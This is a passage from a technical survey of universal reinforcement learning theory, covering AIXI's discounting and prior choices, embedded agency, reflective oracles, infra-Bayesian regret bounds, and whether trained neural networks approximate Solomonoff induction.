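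Small inconsistencies do little harm. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) bounds the loss by adding up the changes in the weights from step to step. The bound implies that an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ loses at most 0.03 in value if it replans at every step and ignores everything beyond the next 459 steps. The two-step window does much worse because it gives full weight to rewards just inside it and none to those just outside.

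### A lifetime in which nothing matters

With a fixed lifetime, an unlucky universal prior can make AIXI completely indifferent. Leike and Hutter construct this indifference prior for an agent that lives $m$ steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. They start with an ordinary universal machine $U$ and define a new machine $U'$, whose programs each begin with a key $s$ of $m$ bits:

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\;a_{1:t})=U(p,\;a_{1:t}\;\mathrm{xor}\;s_{1:t}).$$

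The xor operation flips an action if the matching key bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. The ordinary program $p$ then runs on the altered actions.

Suppose $m=2$ and the agent takes action 0 and then action 1. The keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 turn this sequence into 01, 00, 11 and 10. If the agent takes action 1 twice instead, the same keys produce 11, 10, 01 and 00. Either way, every ordinary program receives each of the four possible sequences exactly once. Because the four keys have equal weight, the probability of any sequence of percepts is the same whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

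Actions may still matter a great deal within each world, but the agent doesn't know which action has which effect. It can't learn this from experience because each key bit applies to only one step.

This machine is much stranger than the one behind the dogmatic prior. For a life of 1,000 steps, it adds 1,000 bits to every ordinary program, while a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.1$ adds about 4. The bound on prediction errors has a similar weakness. If the shortest program is longer than 1,000 bits, the bound is above 1,000 wrong guesses, so it guarantees nothing over 1,000 steps. Increasing the agent's lifetime without changing the machine ends the indifference, because the keys run out.

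An infinite discounted horizon only partly prevents the agent's actions from becoming irrelevant. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 459-bit keys, all policies have values within 0.01 of one another at the start. But actions matter again after step 459, and the rewards after that step make up a growing share of the remaining discounted total.

A fixed lifetime also strengthens the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter can then make any policy the only optimal one for the agent's whole life, rather than only making AIXI closely imitate a computable policy. A fixed lifetime allows only finitely many histories, so every policy is a finite table, and one can choose $\varepsilon$ below the smallest value that the policy has after any history.

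### Looking only one step ahead

Threats of later punishment have no effect on an agent with a one-step horizon. They do with a longer horizon, such as $\gamma=0.99$. Suppose an agent is dogmatic, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, about a policy that predicts every third bit correctly, and has learned that the policy's next answer will be wrong. It still gives that answer, because the policy's later correct answers make obeying worth about 1/3, while disobeying is worth at most 0.091.

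With a one-step horizon, later answers don't affect the value of an action, so following the policy is worth about 0. If the ordinary mixture is confident that the other answer will earn a reward, disobeying is worth close to 0.091. The agent therefore gives the right answer, and the reward it receives shows that the threat was false. Hutter proved in 2005 that AIXI with this horizon succeeds at sequence prediction, and Leike and Hutter contrast his result with the possible failures at longer horizons.

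Short-sightedness does no harm in this task because the agent's guesses don't affect the symbols that follow. In most other tasks it is a serious handicap, because an agent that looks only one step ahead never gives up reward now to gain information or a better position later. In a chess game that gives a reward only at the end, it would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Even so, some proposals for safer agents deliberately divide the agent's life into short episodes.

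### Horizons that grow with age

A growing horizon can make a Bayesian agent explore enough without any added exploration rule. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves this for ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the agent can see the current state, and that state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next. The process is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The result requires that the discount weights have a finite sum and that the ratio $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ approach 1. Quadratic weights meet both conditions, but geometric weights fail the second because their ratio stays at $\gamma < 1$.

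The proof compares the Bayesian agent with a simpler policy $\tilde\pi$ that keeps testing its options and approaches the optimal value in every world of the class. Let $\pi$ be the Bayesian agent's policy. Since $\pi$ has the highest value under the mixture,

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\big(V^*_\nu(h)-V^{\pi}_\nu(h)\big)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\big(V^*_\nu(h)-V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu(h)\big).$$

Here $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the weight of world $\nu$ after history $h$. The right side tends to zero, and no term on the left is negative. The true world keeps a positive weight, so the Bayesian agent's gap in that world tends to zero too.

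The growing horizon makes a policy like $\tilde\pi$ possible. Suppose an agent must give up all reward for 100 steps to run a test. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is 63 per cent of the agent's discounted future at any age. With quadratic weights, it is about 9 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 10,000.

In the example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ gave up on an action after one late failure. With quadratic weights instead, an agent with the same beliefs that fails at step 100 finds another try worthwhile shortly after step 200. The probability of success is still low, but a success would now improve a much longer future. If that try fails, another becomes worthwhile when the agent is roughly twice as old, so it never permanently stops exploring that action.

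The guarantee requires every hypothesis in the agent's class, not just the true world, to be an ergodic Markov decision process. AIXI's class also contains worlds where a single wrong action ends all reward, and a longer horizon doesn't weaken that threat. In the dogmatic example, disobeying is worth at most 0.091 under any discount. Hutter points out that the real world is not ergodic, since a lost arm doesn't grow back, and that nobody can observe it completely.

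In the full class of computable environments, a growing horizon can even make learning harder. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. Kim and Lee extend their guarantee for AIQI beyond geometric discounting, but only to weights whose ratio $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ eventually stays below some number less than 1. Hutter's theorem requires that ratio to approach 1. No discount meets both conditions, so no choice of horizon makes both guarantees apply.

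Orseau examined AIXI's failure to learn in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). A horizon function specifies how far ahead the agent looks at each step. Its computability matters in Leike's proof that AIXI stops exploring, because each stretch without reward in the environment must be long enough to cover all but a fraction $1/t$ of the agent's discounted future. A program that can compute the discount weights can calculate that length. At step 1,000, the stretch must last 688 steps for $\gamma=0.99$ and 999,000 for quadratic weights, and both environments are computable. Orseau concludes that AIXI can be suboptimal with a computable horizon function, but that its behaviour is still the most rational.

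## Must the true world be among the agent's hypotheses?

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that the true world has positive weight in the agent's prior. Leike calls this the realizable setting, in which the data come from an unknown source that belongs to a known class. AIXI's class contains every computable world, but the assumption still fails when the world contains an AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than anything in its class. If two AIXIs play a game against each other, each lies outside the other's hypothesis class.

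Enlarging the class doesn't obviously help, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the worlds it considers. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player always gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also on the list, so the players have a grain of truth about each other. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer on the list. Adding that reply to one player's list changes that player's own best reply, which may be missing from the other player's list, and so on. A solution needs a class that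 contains the agents that are optimal with respect to it.

If the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses, a mixture of them still predicts almost as well as the best one. But we can't infer from this whether the agent acts well.

### An agent inside its world

Nate Soares argued in 2015 that a realistic agent must infer a universe that contains and computes the agent itself. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant developed the point in *Embedded Agency* (2019) by contrasting an agent that is part of its world with someone playing a video game. AIXI is like the player, because nothing in the game can overwrite the player's policy.

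The best-known objection is the anvil problem. A robot that runs an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer, because no hypothesis in its class identifies that computer as the source of its decisions.

AIXI's hypothesis class can express more of this than the objection suggests. Suppose the right action earns 0.8 at each step and the wrong one earns 0. A red button earns 1 once but damages the robot, which then acts at random and averages 0.4. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that expects to keep choosing well values pressing the button at $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.8=0.82$ and not pressing it at 0.8, so it presses. The true value of pressing is 0.46. But a program can predict the rewards correctly by describing a world where the agent's choices have no effect after it presses the button. An agent that gives such a world a probability above about 6 per cent does not press the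 button.

Evidence remains a difficulty, since the agent can't learn from its own destruction. If people correct its beliefs by giving it a history, as Wyeth proposes, that history could include minor damage or the fate of other machines.

Exposed source code is a harder problem because someone who can read the agent's program can respond to what the agent would do, even in situations that never arise. AIXI's environments respond only to the actions it has taken. A reader who could work out AIXI's choices exactly would also be uncomputable, and so fall outside AIXI's hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter favour using reflective oracles to change the class, an approach they call excellent and perhaps underappreciated.

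Wyeth and Hutter concede that this doesn't settle the objection about self-modification. AIXI treats its policy as fixed, so it can't consider replacing it. Reflective oracles let an agent reason about its own program, but the agent still has unlimited computation, so it gains nothing from faster code. Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

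### Predicting actions and percepts together

The simplest repair is to let one universal prior predict the whole history, including the agent's own actions. Researchers had generally assumed that this fails, and Wyeth and Hutter tested the assumption. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's prior to the sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ and predicts each percept from everything before it. After the history $h_{<t}$ and the action $a_t$, a hypothesis $\nu$ has the weight

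$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t}a_t)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(h_{<t}a_t)} .$$

The probabilities on the right-hand side now cover actions as well as percepts, so a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's own actions. In ordinary AIXI, only percepts affect the weights.

Wyeth and Hutter examine an echo environment, where the agent picks 0 or 1 and the percept repeats its choice. Under one hypothesis, A, the actions are fair coin flips and the percept always repeats them. Under another, B, the agent picks 1 nine times out of ten and the percept repeats its choice, but the interaction has a 20 per cent chance of ending before each percept. If the agent always picks 1, A gives each round a probability of 0.5, and B gives it $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. After ten rounds, B's weight relative to A has grown by a factor of 38, although A is right about the world. Ordinary AIXI would compare the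 hypotheses only on their percept predictions, so B's weight relative to A would fall by a fifth in every round.

In this example, a hypothesis that combines B's action probabilities with A's percept probabilities would soon overtake both. We can't always construct one, because a program that can approximate the probabilities of whole histories from below may not be able to do the same for single steps.

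Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictions can fail. For some sequence of actions in the echo environment, joint AIXI infinitely often gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed level less than 1. The probability it gives the whole run of percepts therefore tends to zero. A hundred predictions at 0.9, for example, would bring it below 0.00003. AIXI's usual mixture always gives the same percepts at least a fixed positive probability, because the echo environment is one of its hypotheses. The joint mixture therefore doesn't dominate the usual one, and the standard bound on prediction errors no longer applies. The harmful action sequence must be uncomputable, since predictions from Solomonoff's prior converge to the truth on every computable sequence.

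Rescaling the predictions with Solomonoff's normalization fixes this failure in any deterministic environment in AIXI's class. The rescaled probability of the correct percept tends to 1, whatever the actions are. Rescaling could only work if the wrong percept had almost no probability, so the shortfall must have been semimeasure loss. If that loss is interpreted as death, the predictor kept expecting the interaction to end, as under hypothesis B. Whether rescaling also works in random environments is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

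These theorems allow an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a sequence that misleads it, so nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in ordinary worlds. There is also no useful guarantee that it learns to predict its own actions, because its policy lies outside the class it uses for prediction.

Wyeth and Hutter also define a mixture that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging. It dominates the mixtures of both AIXI and joint AIXI, but it avoids the problem by leaving out how well each hypothesis predicts the actions.

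### How a reflective oracle works

If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this loop. Each agent can query the oracle about the other agent's program instead of running it.

The oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability above $p$?" The machine may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

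The oracle has more freedom with machines that sometimes run forever. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.7. In between, it may answer either way, which effectively divides the remaining 0.2 probability between the two outputs.

The random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the machine would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer no, contradicting $q>1/2$. A value below 1/2 fails similarly. With $q=1/2$, the machine outputs each symbol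 half the time, and the oracle's answers are consistent.

Leike and colleagues use this device to build a class that contains its own optimal agents:

1. By asking about one threshold after another, a program can narrow down the probability of each output. These probabilities add up to 1 even for machines that sometimes run forever. The program can therefore list a class of proper probability measures that includes all the computable ones.

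2. A machine with the oracle can compute a mixture of the whole class, so the mixture belongs to the class. The diagonal argument showed that this is impossible for ordinary programs. Here, a machine that always outputs what the mixture considers less likely eventually has to choose almost at random.

3. To choose between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the agent asks about a machine that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\big)$. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.6, this probability is 0.55. It is above 1/2, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, either answer is fine.

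4. The optimal agent is therefore a machine with access to the oracle. A computable game that contains several such agents belongs to the class too, so each agent gives positive weight to the world it is in.

The third step solves the problem of ties, which made exact optimality harder to compute than near-optimality for AIXI.

Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Their program lists all questions and gives provisional answers to the first $k$, with a precision of $2^{-k}$. It runs the machines in those questions for $k$ steps to check that nothing contradicts the answers. It then moves on to $k+1$ questions, and backtracks if it can't find a consistent extension. There are finitely many options at each level, so the answers eventually settle. With such an oracle, an exactly optimal agent over this class is limit computable, which is a better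 computability result than anyone has proved for exact AIXI.

### Learning to play against equals

A grain of truth lets agents predict each other, but it doesn't make them explore. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first wins a round if the two coins show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. With suitable dogmatic priors, the first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Each correctly predicts its own rewards, yet either could win every round by changing its strategy.

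The goal in such games is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by doing so. An $\varepsilon$-best response is a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reply to the other players.

| Agents | What they know about the game | Result |
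|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with dogmatic priors | Nothing specific | May never approach an equilibrium |
| Bayesian | The rules and their own payoffs in a repeated game where they see all moves | Play eventually resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium |
| Thompson sampling | Nothing specific | The probability that each agent plays an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1 |

The result for Thompson sampling holds in every computable game, including games that never repeat, and the agents needn't know that other players exist. However, it covers only situations that arise, so the agents may still respond badly in situations they never reach.

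The result for Bayesian agents builds on a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. Leike and colleagues stated that the result followed immediately from their construction, provided all the agents know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues supplied the missing proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) and showed that the agents don't need this knowledge.

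Earlier work had suggested that no rich class could contain a grain of truth. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four natural conditions at once. One of them, purity, requires that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the random one takes with at least some fixed probability. The oracle class violates purity because some of its random strategies use the oracle to randomize in ways that no deterministic strategy in the class can follow.

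Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another obstacle. If chance shifts every payoff by a small real number, two actions almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players never randomize. In matching pennies, they then fail to predict each other, because a player who could predict a deterministic opponent would exploit that opponent. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their countable class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued shifts and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value. Their solution therefore relies on exact ties, which small random changes in the payoffs would break.

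All the agents must also use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they may treat ties and computations that never halt differently. Wyeth and colleagues call sharing an oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts itself, and they use it to construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI.

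### When the other player is like you

In these games, each agent still treats its own choices as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) removes this separation. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including how the agent itself will behave. The agent learns from its own actions as well as its percepts, and chooses the action that, treated as evidence, gives the highest expected future reward.

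Joint AIXI does much the same, but the paper adds the condition that the true universe, including the agent's own behaviour, has positive prior weight. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem then applies to the whole history, so the agent also learns to predict its own behaviour.

An agent's own choice can now be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players each earn 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Standard game theory treats the other player's choice as independent and recommends defecting, which always earns more against a fixed choice. If the agent instead believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability $q$, the expected rewards are

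$$\text{cooperate: }0.6q,\qquad\text{defect: }0.2q+(1-q)=1-0.8q .$$

Cooperating is better when $q$ is above about 0.71. Two identical copies with accurate beliefs would therefore cooperate.

The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior always creates some dependence of this kind between an agent's policy and its environment. If two agents run the same 1,000-bit program, describing them separately takes about 2,000 bits, but describing the program once, with an instruction to run it twice, takes little more than 1,000. The prior therefore strongly favours universes with similar agents.

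The main theorem on behaviour is that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to the other agents' choices. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, in which these beliefs reflect the real similarities between the agents.

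The weaker result allows mistaken beliefs. If two agents always cooperate, their history fits both "the other player does what I do" and "the other player always cooperates". Cooperating is the best choice only under the first belief, but the agents never defect, so they never find out which is true.

The paper constructs a Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles, to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. The inductor covers all computable universes and also universes containing agents that use it themselves. The paper proves that such an inductor exists, so the condition can hold for a very broad class of universes. The agents that can predict one another this way all use the same inductor, which is much like assuming that they share an oracle.

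### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Reflective oracles make the hypothesis class large enough to contain the true world, while infra-Bayesianism, which Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2020, makes the hypotheses less specific. A hypothesis can specify a set of possible probabilities rather than the exact probability of every outcome, and the agent judges each action by its expected result under the worst member of the set.

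*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements well, but the people around it are much harder to predict and may react to its earlier actions. A hypothesis can be precise about the robot's movements while allowing a wide range of human behaviour.

In their framework, the agent makes $T$ decisions. A hypothesis $M$ gives each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over outcomes. Nature may choose a different member of the set each time, even in response to the agent's past actions. The hypothesis is true if nature always stays within the set. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is

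$$\max_{\theta\text{ consistent with }M}\Big(T\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_\theta^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is nature's actual behaviour. The first term is the reward that the agent could have secured if it had known $M$ from the start.

Suppose one lever pays 1 with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The second lever guarantees an average of 0.4, so an agent with low regret gets at least about that much in the long run. If the agent's hypothesis class also contains the true hypothesis that the first lever's probability is always at least 0.65, the agent must eventually average about 0.65 or more. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis in its class therefore does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

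The premise is therefore weaker but still present, because at least one useful hypothesis must be true. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it isn't useful because it guarantees nothing.

Appel and Kosoy's agent learns which hypotheses hold by running a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market's odds are the agent's predictions. If a hypothesis is true and the odds violate it, its bettor profits on average. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays constant, which limits how much any bettor can win and therefore how far the predictions can stray from a true hypothesis. With 1,024 hypotheses and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the total error, measured as a squared distance between distributions, is at most about 12.2, however many decisions the agent makes.

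Another bettor profits when the odds overestimate the reward. Over a million decisions, this limits the total overestimate to about 4,700, or less than 0.005 per decision.

The total regret is then at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the limit on overestimated reward and $\delta$ is the failure probability. The decision-estimation coefficient, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$, measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while several hypotheses still look alike. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of decisions grows. If the coefficient shrinks quickly enough as $\varepsilon$ does, the average regret tends to zero.

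For tasks made up of repeated episodes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of about $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they don't know whether an efficient one could achieve the same bound. Their results cover finite classes and some infinite ones, but not the class of all computable worlds.

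They also don't solve the problem of traps. A hypothesis must assign each action a set of distributions that doesn't depend on the history. In the heaven-and-hell world, going left may bring a reward of 1 or 0, depending on the first move, so the set for going left must allow both. The guaranteed reward is then 0, so an agent stuck in hell has no regret. Treating each life as one episode would avoid this, but only for an agent that gets many lives.

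*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working agent of this kind and tests it on Newcomb's problem, which resembles the case of exposed source code. A predictor reads the agent's policy and puts \$10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. An open box always contains \$1. If the predictor is right with probability $a$, taking only the closed box earns $10a$ dollars on average, and taking both earns $11-10a$. The agent chose the option with the higher average payoff both above and below the break-even point, $a=0.55$. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

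In another experiment, the better of two levers could also cause a loss of 1,000 in risky worlds. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered such a loss in 4 per cent of runs. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a probability of only 1 per cent did so in 65 per cent of runs, while one with an accurate prior matched the infra-Bayesian agent. Both Bayesian agents had the true world among their hypotheses, so the experiment shows the danger of an inaccurate prior, not of a missing hypothesis. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution worked against it when 99 per cent of worlds were safe. Its median regret was then 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds grow in proportion to time, so the bounds don't guarantee that average regret per step approaches zero.

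## Do trained neural networks meet any of the premises?

A trained neural network fails the premises of unlimited computation and separation from the environment, because it runs on finite hardware inside the world it affects. It is also computable, so by the diagonal argument it predicts some computable sequence badly. But training a network to predict can bring it close to a Bayesian mixture, with the training data acting as the prior. It is close only on average over those data, and an agent that plans can steer into the situations where its predictions are worst.

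### Early approximations of AIXI

Researchers first tried to approximate AIXI directly. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the program based on context tree weighting that Kim and Lee later compared with AIQI. It still uses a Bayesian mixture as its belief, so the dominance argument applies, but only over models that depend on a limited number of past symbols, and with a constant that slowly shrinks.

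*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared several universal agents in a 10×10 maze. The agent senses only which neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent loses 1 for moving over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

Even this small world required a narrow hypothesis class. A list of all 6×6 mazes with only two kinds of tile would have $2^{36}$ entries, or about 70 billion. Aslanides and colleagues therefore used narrower classes. One contained only the possible locations of the rewarding tile, and another treated the contents of each tile as independent. The Bayesian agent explored more and collected more reward with the second class, because it had more left to learn. With either class, it had effectively stopped exploring by about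 step 150.

Planning limited the agents even more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon was 459 steps, but the agents looked only 6 steps ahead. Thompson sampling, which has an optimality guarantee that AIXI lacks, did worse than the Bayesian agent. It picks a possible location for the reward tile, goes there and waits, but if the location is more than 6 steps away, it can't plan a route there. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of 10. The guarantee is for an agent that can plan optimally in the world it has sampled, so it didn't cover the agent in the experiment.

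The experiments also relied on the premise of bounded utility, because the planner divides each estimated value by the number of steps times the range of possible rewards, here $6\times110=660$. One agent in the study values improbable observations, and its utility, $-\log\xi$, has no upper limit, so its programmers had to choose a limit arbitrarily.

### What plays the part of the prior?

A neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review of research on this question, identifies the training data as the counterpart of the prior. Suppose each training sequence comes from a task drawn at random, and training adjusts the network to minimize its log loss. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the mixture of all the tasks, weighted by how often they occur in training.

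For example, suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time. After three heads, the odds in favour of the first coin are about 12.7 to 1, so the best estimate of the probability of another head is 0.67. A perfectly trained network would make this prediction without changing its weights, because it has learned how to respond to the sequence so far.

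The people who collect the data therefore choose the prior, whether or not they mean to. A task that never occurs in the data has zero weight in the prior, and *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that no prompt can make an ideal predictor of this kind converge on it. A real network may still generalize to such a task, but the Bayesian account doesn't explain why.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to make the training data resemble samples from Solomonoff's prior. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. They then trained five kinds of network, in three sizes, to predict the output, using 64 million sequences per training run. With unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect training, a network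 would converge to a version of Solomonoff's prior with the same limits on time and length.

Nobody can calculate the exact Solomonoff predictions, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a loose upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, based on shortened versions of the programs that had produced the data. Every network had a loss below this limit, so the networks had found regularities in the data, but because the limit is loose, we don't know how close they came to the ideal. Larger networks did better, and output from longer programs was harder to predict. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also became slightly more accurate on a separate set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

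A universal predictor should also cope with unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw text, image or audio data, and on combinations of these. Prediction and compression are equivalent, so compression measures how well a network predicts. Even these small networks could do well on several kinds of data, but they generally transferred poorly to kinds missing from their training, and less well than large foundation models do.

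### Does training approximate Bayesian updating?

The clearest evidence comes from data for which researchers can compute the exact Bayesian answer. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on binary sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. Context tree weighting is the optimal predictor for these sequences. The largest transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network with a running memory) matched it on 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols, the same length as in training.

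On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did much better. An exact Bayesian predictor would have kept improving with more data. The transformers had learned to approximate Bayesian updating at the lengths they were trained on, but not at longer ones.

Large language models have no known exact answer to compare with, but researchers can test their consistency. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next observation. After two heads and one tail, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 3/5. Another head would raise this to 2/3, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The average is

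$$\tfrac35\times\tfrac23+\tfrac25\times\tfrac12=\tfrac35 .$$

According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violate this condition. The review attributes the violations to the gap between real networks and the ideal, since the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for perfectly trained networks. This explanation is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test on a language model unless someone can measure the gap independently.

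### Do networks prefer short programs?

A network's design may favour some hypotheses before it sees any data. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite several studies in which networks with random initial weights tended to compute simple functions. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes a framework that treats the randomly initialized network as a prior over predictors. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) presents evidence that training also favours simplicity in networks whose weights can take only two values.

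None of this establishes that networks weigh hypotheses as Solomonoff's prior does. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that low prediction loss is not evidence that they do. Ordinary compression programs also shorten regular data, but without evaluating all the programs that could have produced it. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a compressor that looks for repeated strings finds none that help.

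The criticism is sound, but it matters less for prediction than the paper's title suggests. The classical bound on prediction errors requires the truth to have positive weight, but the weights don't have to be based on program length. A simplicity bias helps if the processes the network encounters are simple in the sense the bias favours. In the maze experiments, an agent that preferred hypotheses near the top of its list beat a Bayesian agent with equal weights when the reward was certain. Hypotheses near the top placed the reward close to the start, so the agent checked nearby tiles thoroughly before going further.

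Sterkenburg relates this to the basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and make it fail in others. A trained network's assumptions come from its data, design and training procedure, and nobody can yet write them down as a list of weights.

### Does anything like dominance hold?

A network usually gives every possible next symbol some positive probability, so it dominates every process, but the dominance constant may shrink too fast to guarantee anything. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, replace dominance with a condition closer to how networks are trained. They assume that the network's total log loss on training sequences exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most $\eta$ on average.

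Consider a task $\mu$ with weight $w$ in the training mixture. With $\eta$ in nats, Li and Teng prove that the network's total expected squared error on this task is at most

$$\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/w)}+\sqrt{\eta/w}\Big)^2 .$$

For the exact mixture, $\eta=0$ and the limit is the usual $\ln(1/w)$. The table shows the effect of an excess loss of 0.01 nats per sequence.

| Weight of the task in training | Limit on error, exact mixture | Limit on error, $\eta=0.01$ |
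|---|---|---|
| $1/2$ | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| $2^{-10}$ | 6.9 | 34 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 13.9 | about 11,300 |
| $2^{-30}$ | 20.8 | about 10.8 million |

A trained network can predict badly on rare tasks because errors on them hardly affect the training loss. Suppose a deterministic task starts with a string to which the mixture gives probability $2^{-20}$. Replacing a prediction after that string with a coin flip raises the average loss by at most $0.69\times2^{-20}$ nats. If the total increase is limited to 0.01 nats, about 15,000 consecutive predictions can still be coin flips, although the exact mixture might have predicted nearly all of those symbols correctly. Li and Teng prove that under a universal prior, infinitely many tasks allow errors of order $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$.

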